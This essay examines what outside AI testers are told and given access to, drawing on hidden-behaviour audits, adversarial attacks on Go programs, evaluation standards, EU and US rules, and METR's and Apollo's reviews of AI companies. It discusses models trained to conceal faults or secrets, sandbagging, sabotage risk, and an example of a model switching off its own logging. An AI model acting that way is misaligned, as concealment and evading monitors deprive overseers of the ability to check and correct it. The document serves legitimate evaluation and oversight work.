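| The same tools, with a second model writing varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| A white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three black-box tools were useful, but the agents often failed to use them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the tools, the agent never used it. Agents did much better when a second model used the tools for them. The honesty tool did harm because it often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

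White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training in concealment. Some gains were much larger than the average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and agents with ordinary chat discovered this in 1 of 16 runs, while agents that could also see which concepts were active inside the model discovered it in 8. Two of the black-box tools with a second model's help still did better, with 15.

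Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, and asked a smaller model to guess it. Information from inside the secret-keeping model usually improved the guesses, but the best black-box methods did better, succeeding more than 90% of the time with two of the three kinds of secret. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

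These results weaken Casper and colleagues' case for looking inside models, though mainly for AI investigators with current tools. The agents in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model or a human specialist might get more from the same tools. The agents also couldn't train the models they were investigating, and training was the most useful kind of access in the sandbagging game. The researchers planted every fault, and a fault that arises by accident may be harder or easier to find.

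The experiments provide much less evidence about outside-the-box information. Cywiński and colleagues told every guesser what kind of secret to look for, because they thought a single guess would otherwise be hopeless. That is a sort of briefing, which they evidently expected to help a great deal. But since every guesser received it, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

### A weakness that became public

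The clearest record of what happens after people learn of a weakness comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo. It could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights.

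The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers added a rule to block the trick, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, which won 95.7% of games even when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be much stronger than the best humans. Training the new adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

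The new adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness until an attacker with free use of the network found it. The comparison is only weak evidence that such access helps testers, because most of those players were trying to improve their game rather than find faults.

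Once the weakness was known, people could use it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way.

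The adversary, which had learned to attack KataGo specifically, won only 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Humans who understood the general idea of the attack could beat both. For a skilled attacker, a good description of a weakness may therefore be more useful than exact instructions for exploiting it in one system. This makes it harder to decide how much detail is safe to share, because a list that names only types of weakness may not be much safer than one with working attacks.

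Disclosure also helped the defender. Wang and colleagues gave game records to KataGo's developer, David Wu. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the old adversary with modest lookahead. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version, even when KataGo looked much further ahead.

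In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried harder to find a lasting defence. They first tested newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move. They also tried a different type of neural network, but the new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary retrained against it.

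They also had the defender and the attacker take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers when it could look ahead. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games against it at one setting. When the defender looked further ahead, that adversary won only 4%, so this training had at least made attacks harder.

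Tseng and colleagues found that any one attack was easy to defend against, but that variants kept getting through. This weakens the argument that a developer can safely share a weakness once it has patched it. OpenAI's one-day fix for ChatGPT Agent may have removed the flaws completely, since they were specific faults in a product. But if the fault lies in what a model has learned, a patch may stop only the examples that testers reported, and attackers could still use the old report as a starting point. For the same reason, a developer should probably show testers patched weaknesses so that they can look for variants.

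Testing a Go program avoids many of the difficulties of testing a chatbot. The rules of Go determine who won, but people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The adversary could also play any number of games against an unchanging copy of the program, while a company can ban an account or alter a filter during an attack on its chatbot. The adversary received no documents, so the experiments can't show what a briefing would have added.

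Go is also a relatively easy game to defend. A player has few legal moves compared with what someone can type into a chatbot, and a Go program doesn't have to stay helpful to its opponent. Humans can learn to avoid the ring attack after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues therefore expected robustness to be harder to achieve elsewhere.

### Whether a briefing narrows the search

A briefing could lead testers to find fewer weaknesses by narrowing where they look. A tester who reads that a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations may spend her whole week on long conversations and never try uploading an image.

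One of the AuditBench set-ups comes closest to a controlled test of whether better-informed testers find more. Before the agents started, an automated testing program called Petri had held 106 conversations with each model. The agents could read summaries of the 50 that Petri had rated most worrying or strange, and could look up the full transcripts. They succeeded in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents that had only ordinary chat. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the other agents almost never considered.

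The summaries helped agents notice some behaviours but hindered them with others. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with the summaries noticed that a model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 for agents without them. But they noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without the summaries.

This is weaker evidence against briefing than it may seem. Petri's standard instructions mostly give a model dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so many of the summaries had little to do with the planted behaviours. A developer's list of confirmed weaknesses should be more relevant. The overall gap of 4.6 points also rests on only 14 behaviours, and a different 14 might have reversed it. Still, even relevant summaries weren't always enough. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy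 even though the summaries described exactly that change.

As a control, Cywiński and colleagues also gave their guessers irrelevant information, taken from inside the original model, which had never learned the secret. The guessers mostly did no better than without it, and sometimes did worse. A long list of minor or outdated weaknesses might distract human testers in the same way.

In Go, the starting point seems to have influenced what the adversaries found. Most of those in the follow-up study began as copies of one that had already learned the ring attack, and these learned more ways to capture rings. Two began from an earlier version that hadn't yet learned it. One of them still ended up capturing rings, while the other found a new attack that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The new attack won 91% of games at one setting, although it did less well when KataGo searched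 further ahead. Two programs are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the worry that people who start from known faults will mostly find similar ones.

There is less evidence from human testers. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, described a red-teaming exercise on Microsoft's Bing chat in which the testers had a list of known risks and still found new ones. But every tester in that account had the list, so we can't tell whether they would have found more or fewer new risks without it. A proper comparison of testers with and without a list would need to count only faults that weren't on it, since briefed testers could otherwise score well by confirming what the company already knew.

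If briefing narrows the search, a developer can brief some testers and leave others to explore. As a rough estimate from the AuditBench figures, assuming runs are independent, two agents without summaries would catch the deference to users about 46% of the time and the concern for animals almost always. A pair in which only one agent had the summaries would catch them about 74% and 97% of the time, respectively. The summaries made an unusually large difference on these two behaviours, so the usual benefit would be smaller. Alternatively, the developer can let the same testers work unbriefed for the first few days and then show them the list, which also provides a record of what they could find without help.

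A second objection is that a briefed test is less like a real attack. This matters if the company wants to know how long an ordinary criminal would take to get past its safeguards, because a tester who has read the design will be faster. Black-box testing is better for that purpose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* similarly favours black-box testing on the grounds that its results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. If the company wants to find and repair faults, it matters less whether a criminal would have found them the same way.

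Real attackers may also know more than the company assumes. They can read published research, buy leaked documents or share discoveries with one another, as Go players did. A test in which the attacker knows nothing might therefore make the system look safer than it is. Testers can address much of the problem by using non-public information to find a fault and then trying to reproduce it from an ordinary account. The Go researchers did roughly this when their expert repeated the adversary's attack on a public server. If a fault appears only when the company has switched some protections off, the company can treat it as less urgent than one that any customer could trigger.

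## What standards and laws require, and what testers receive

Nobody has measured how much a briefing helps human testers, so standards bodies and lawmakers have had to decide what developers should tell testers without that evidence. Most use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", which leave much of the decision to the developer.

### A standard written by evaluators

In 2025 Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI systems. They wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members carry out such evaluations. The forum listed speakers for its launch event from METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

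AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the system whatever they like, and ideally they should also see its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should also decide for themselves what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

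According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it), information about the training process and data, and the results of the company's own earlier tests. It also recommends that they be told about the system's known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues do not mention past conversations with users, but they say their list is incomplete.

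The wording limits all of this to what is relevant to the evaluation. The standard calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should get the information "as relevant". Suppose a company hires a tester to measure its model's knowledge of viruses, and the company knows that its filters tend to fail in long conversations. It could reasonably decide that this weakness has nothing to do with her assignment, and she couldn't object because she wouldn't know about it. Limiting disclosure to relevant information works well enough for system prompts, which every tester knows exist, but only the company can judge whether an undisclosed weakness is relevant.

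AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has adopted it and published an account of how it follows it. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will release, and for another without filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge a capability or safeguard, it says so in its public report. The developer sees the report first and can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove. The developer can't have a result removed for being unflattering, and SecureBio tells readers whether any cuts affect its conclusions.

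A developer that turns down a request from SecureBio therefore risks little more than a mention of the refusal in a report. Readers could still treat the refusal as bad news, as Grossman's buyers do. But SecureBio's examples of requests are all for versions of the model, not for a list of known weaknesses. It is also unclear how far the publishing rules extend. CNA reported that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish under their 2026 arrangement, which seems to conflict with full control over its reports unless the approval covers only confidential details.

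Adan and colleagues instead criticise AEF-1 for assuming that evaluators can get decent access in the first place. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any model itself. Across the twelve projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on someone else's computers, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. Such evaluators may find it risky to complain about an inadequate briefing, because the organisation that gave it may also be paying for their computing.

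### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to give companies and testers more exact terms than "sufficient" or "deep". Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Black-box access before release, including versions without safety training; written-out reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning; the probability of each possible next word; the filters' responses | The model's full internal state; training towards a goal of the tester's choice; direct access to the filters |
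| **Information** | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from training; the company's assertions about its own tests; design and performance of the filters | How the company ran its own tests; settings for tools and for generating text | Full internal test reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data; filter thresholds; prompts used in safety training |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
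| **Suggested use** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think level 1 supports only basic assurance, because testers at that level will probably find only the obvious vulnerabilities. At level 2, testers can target their work better and test the safeguards harder. Level 3 would probably allow the most accurate assessment of the risks.

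At level 2, testers can also see the probability the model assigns to each word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 3 times in 1,000. A tester who asks the question 100 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing that answer, and she may conclude that the model won't give it. If she can see the probabilities, she can read the 0.3% directly. This is less useful when the dangerous answer is a page long and could take many forms. The probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design, such as its size, which is one reason companies are wary of showing them.

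The ranking is based on published research and conversations with experts rather than on a trial of the three levels. The experiments on hidden behaviours support parts of it. Training the model was very useful in the sandbagging game, which favours level 2 over level 1. But in AuditBench, tools for looking inside models helped AI investigators only slightly or made their results worse, so moving from level 2 to level 3 may help less than the labels suggest, at least until the tools improve. The extra documents at level 3 might be more useful than the extra model access.

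The paper elsewhere counts a list of known vulnerabilities among the minimal disclosures, but doesn't include one in any of the three levels. Testers at level 3 would presumably find many weaknesses in the internal reports and transcripts, while testers at levels 1 and 2 would have to ask. The omission may be an oversight, because Charnock and colleagues cite the documented vulnerabilities that government testers received as an example of what belongs at level 2. None of the levels includes records of customers' conversations.

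Charnock and colleagues' treatment of time is also puzzling. They describe testers at level 1 as having too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, yet the minimum is the same 20 business days as at level 2, and they argue elsewhere that 20 days is enough for both. They are more convincing about shorter periods. With three weeks or less, testers mostly have to use existing tools and public benchmarks, and have no time to read extra documents. A company could therefore hand over many files a few days before release without improving the test much.

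Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 now. They say companies can manage the remaining security risks with measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and logs of which files a visitor opened. They acknowledge that company staff would have to set these up, and that those who know how may be busy. In January 2026 they knew of no leading company that had told outside evaluators more about its training data than level 1 calls for, or given them more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a model whose weights were secret.

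### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits only its signatories. Other companies have to satisfy the Act in some other way.

Companies that have signed the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluation teams should get the model's specification (a description of how it is meant to behave), the system prompt, training data, test sets and past evaluation results, but only as appropriate to the risk and the method. A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches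 for qualified evaluators and finds none.

Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to three standards the Code offers for deciding what is appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They put best practice at level 1, and treat it as the minimum, largely because leading companies already provide black-box access before release. They derived the rest of level 1 from other parts of the Code. For example, outside evaluators have to assess whether a company's safeguards work, so they need to know how the filters are built. Once a model is on the market, companies must also let outsiders study the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written-out reasoning. Charnock and colleagues reason that showing testers the same things before release should be about as safe and cost about the same.

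They acknowledge that this is an interpretation and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Also, if the minimum is whatever leading companies normally do, those companies can keep it low by continuing to do little. The specific provisions on time and safeguards are more useful to testers because a company can't weaken them by doing less.

None of the provisions that Charnock and colleagues cite mentions a list of known weaknesses. The duty to share past evaluation results would cover many known weaknesses, but it could easily miss a fault that staff noticed by accident or a customer reported. The provisions do even less to give testers past interaction data. Outsiders who monitor a released model get access to the model, which is different from seeing what its users did with it.

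The Commission may give its own evaluators much more. The Act allows them to work through an ordinary programming interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, commented on draft rules under which these means would include the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The institute supported the change, partly because it thought clear rules would make long court fights over access less likely.

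An evaluator with an employee's access could probably learn a lot about known weaknesses. But the draft provision concerns technical means of examining a model, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover a spreadsheet of unfixed bugs. The Commission has a separate power to demand documents. These powers help evaluators working for the Commission, but they give no rights to METR or to an academic with an ordinary account.

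### The United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could have an external auditor and still limit what the auditor sees, and none of the reported commitments deals with known weaknesses or past conversations.

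California legislators considered two bills on outside checks in 2025, neither of which became law that year. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made auditors register with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law required. Registration might have helped companies decide whom to trust with sensitive information, but it wouldn't have obliged them to share any.

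Researchers who design private verification bodies of this kind want them to see much more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) divides the evidence into "upstream" information, which the developer holds, and "downstream" information about what happens when people use the system. Upstream information includes test procedures and records of errors before release. Downstream information includes operational logs, records of incidents and complaints, and interviews with staff at the organisations that use the system.

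That second list covers past interaction data more directly than AEF-1, the Code or the accord seems to. But developers may not have that data. If a hospital uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, the hospital may hold complaints that the developer never sees. Often nobody collects such information. A law that required developers to share their records would not cover the hospital's, and would not require anyone to collect the missing information.

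### What companies provide

The companies' own descriptions of outside testing are as heavily qualified as the rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body, says its members arrange third-party assessments "where appropriate". These may confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply expertise that the company lacks. These are good reasons to invite testers, but the company decides whether to do so.

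OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red teaming takes a similar approach to briefings. Besides known limitations and safeguards, its instructions to testers may name the areas that OpenAI most wants them to examine. But the paper only describes how OpenAI designs a testing campaign, and it doesn't entitle testers to any particular document. Some of this flexibility is sensible because OpenAI sometimes wants people to explore without being steered, and the AuditBench results suggest that a poorly chosen briefing can misdirect them. The same flexibility would also let OpenAI leave out something embarrassing.

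Government institutes working on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards received much more than this, including Anthropic's list of documented vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues treat these two cases as the state of the art, but the argument for sharing weaknesses is clearest for safeguard testing.

The same institutes don't always get such good terms. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week, roughly a quarter of the 20 business days in the Code. UK AISI's experience suggests that a company's willingness to share depends as much on the exercise as on its trust in the tester. A company can wait for testers to finish a long project to strengthen a classifier, but it has a launch date to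 meet when they test a model before release.

Some reports from 2025 were more encouraging. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI gave METR a longer testing period for GPT-5 and access to the model's written-out reasoning. An attestation like the one OpenAI gave METR offers a tester some protection against being badly wrong, but it doesn't help her find anything new, and its reliability depends on the person who signs it.

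The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes another set of terms for testing before release, apparently Google DeepMind's, since they refer to its "Critical Capability Levels". The developer sets a usage quota to suit each tester. It doesn't log or keep testers' questions or the model's answers unless the testers agree to share them, which addresses the worry that the company will train on their tests. Testers choose their own methods and spend an agreed amount of time. They then give the company their analyses and raw data, and its own experts rate how serious each problem is and write the internal reports.

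These terms protect the tester's secrets rather well, but they protect her independence less. AEF-1 would have evaluators control how they present their results, whereas here the company's staff make the final judgement of severity. A tester who considers a fault serious might never learn that the company rated it minor, unless she publishes her own account or sees the internal report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

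The most detailed public example of what a company will show an outsider comes from METR and Anthropic. Since 2025 Anthropic has written reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR mainly checks Anthropic's argument rather than building its own case about how dangerous the model is.

The first report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By comparing the drafts, METR could see what would be withheld from the public and judge whether each redaction was reasonable.

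One confidential detail was the increase in effective computing power from each model to the next. This mattered because part of Anthropic's case was that its newer models were not very different from older ones that had caused no disasters. METR could compare this claim with the figures, but the public had to take it on trust. The figures would be valuable to a competitor, but it is hard to see how an attacker would use them, so some of what a company redacts in a safety report may have little to do with misuse.

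METR (2025) also asked Anthropic for specific assurances about the models that the report covered, and followed up with written questions and interviews with employees. One exchange led Anthropic to discover a misunderstanding among its staff about how its training methods might affect the readability of a model's written-out reasoning. Anthropic couldn't have included this in a briefing document because it didn't know about the misunderstanding until METR asked. Being able to question employees may be as important to outside reviewers as receiving documents.

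METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk. Its agreement is more informative because it read more than the public version, but Anthropic had still selected most of the evidence METR used. If Anthropic knew of a weakness but didn't think it was relevant to sabotage, METR would have learned of it only by asking the right question.

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, shows how awkward it can be to review a document that keeps changing. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version dated 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March, and METR (2026) published a review of each. When the reviews came out on 12 March, the public version had not been updated to match the second one, so readers didn't yet have even a redacted copy of the text METR had reviewed. METR said it expected an update with similar content and would revise its review if the changes affected its opinion.

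METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's case and what Anthropic redacted from the public version, then considers whether the report contained enough information. The reviewers thought the report presented most of the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in some places. Even a reviewer with complete access may have to leave a question open if nobody has done the analysis needed to answer it.

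METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic again gave METR non-public materials, and METR also used confidential information from an earlier review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

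That doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But the finding is much more informative because METR had seen at least some of the confidential material. If it had read only the public report, Anthropic could have replied that the missing support was confidential. METR also used information from the earlier review, which an evaluator new to the company would have had to gather again. However, an evaluator who keeps returning may become too comfortable with the company, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating the people who work inside developers.

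As with the sabotage report, METR published two reviews of this section, one of the text as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's changes. METR (2026) told readers to use the original. This practice is useful because if a company revises its argument after a private review, and the public sees only the improved argument and a review of that, outsiders can't tell how good the company's reasoning was before anyone checked it.

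METR has also tried writing the main report itself. Between February and March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. Readers still can't check this, but METR has put its reputation behind it. A company that makes its own redactions could publish the same kind of statement, though fewer people would believe it.

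Outside review was still optional for at least some of these reports in the summer of 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep Anthropic to its public mission, could request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report, which covered events up to 15 July. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

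## Evaluators working inside AI companies

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic had selected most of the evidence. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works temporarily inside the developer's offices or internal systems and can look for evidence herself. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators in, and by mid-November both companies had agreed terms with some of them.

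Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains what these evaluators could do that ordinary outside testers can't. They could observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and question employees directly. They could also check whether the company keeps its own safety promises. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic later compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic admitted that the comparison is imperfect; banks, for example, don't choose their examiners.

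Embedded evaluators could also learn of weaknesses they wouldn't have known to ask about. For example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that last month's model kept switching off its own logging, an evaluator could ask for the records that afternoon. But the engineer would have to be free to talk to her, and the company would have to let her read the records and publish what she finds.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

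In October 2026, Anthropic gave the six METR employees desks, company hardware, and access close to that of its own risk teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks (the risks that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend). An information barrier prevents other METR researchers from seeing the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

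METR cannot see legally privileged material or customer data. Without customer data, it would have trouble finding a fault that shows up mainly in ordinary users' conversations. Anthropic also withholds the model's architecture (its basic design) because it fears leaks by evaluators, who may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

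Evaluators inside AI companies sometimes need information that would also be valuable to competitors. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators would need to know about the design to judge whether monitors could catch the model misbehaving.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained. Readers then know about the dispute, though they can't judge who is right. METR also told Reuters that its report would describe the limits of its access.

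These terms go somewhat further than METR's earlier arrangements. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report soon after the announcement, on 20 October and 5 November. The November review dealt with automated research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that a recent account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work had raised fears that companies were close to building self-improving AI. So METR seems able to publish alarming things about Anthropic. This isn't a very hard test of the terms, though, because a finding that Claude greatly speeds up research may also impress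 investors. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its safety commitments would be a better test.

### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. According to CNA, the lowest tier is for narrow investigations, and evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish the results. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

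SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

According to Clubic, Anthropic starts new evaluators at the lowest level to find out whether they can keep a secret and do the work. That is reasonable given those aims, but a secure room and a confidentiality agreement would protect secrets without control over the evaluator's conclusions. SecureBio is also judging Anthropic's report while Anthropic judges whether to promote SecureBio. An evaluator in that position might soften a criticism without being asked.

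### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Its work will include red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, though it thinks pooled funds or governments should pay in the long run.

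On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be independent, with no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess and no payment that depends on what they find. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

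If Accenture published a harsh report, it could lose the evaluation contract and might also damage a partnership that sells Anthropic's products to Accenture's clients, or at least upset the colleagues who run it. No one has shown that this has influenced Faculty's work, which had barely begun. Accenture can presumably also hire and train evaluators much faster than a small non-profit could. Still, Clubic lists financial independence among Anthropic's requirements for an evaluator, and Anthropic is making an exception for the first one it named.

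METR avoids most of this problem. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It relies on donations and can't accept any from employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can pay to send six people to Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

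An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs that company to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had shaped some of their decisions in writing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face incident. A legal right of access might remove that worry in a way that donations can't.

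### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI calls them embedded assessors. According to an OpenAI post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what they receive depends on the needs of each evaluation and may include source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They may also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

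Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice. The commentator thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will check:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
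- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, and behaviours that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. The records and flagged behaviours probably include many of the weaknesses OpenAI already knows about. But Mother Jones, citing Apollo's announcement, reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

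METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can examine records of what the model did during training and testing, alerts from the monitors, and model checkpoints. This gives METR a large set of raw agent records, whereas the companies that let it review their risk reports mostly gave it documents and answers. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

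Transluce has only six weeks to assess whether OpenAI's tests of model alignment are good enough and broad enough. According to thezvi, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks should follow in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect decisions to release models. That information could be more revealing than the tests, because a company can run an excellent test and ignore the results.

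Goodfire will study the inside of OpenAI's models during training to help fix unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. The arrangement looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its job differs from that of an evaluator who reports to the public.

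### What employees can tell an assessor

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team can interview. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. So an engineer who thinks colleagues are hiding a fault can't tell Apollo about it without OpenAI finding out. The team would probably never be able to follow up a lunchtime remark about a model that switched off its logging, for example, unless the engineer who made it was on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

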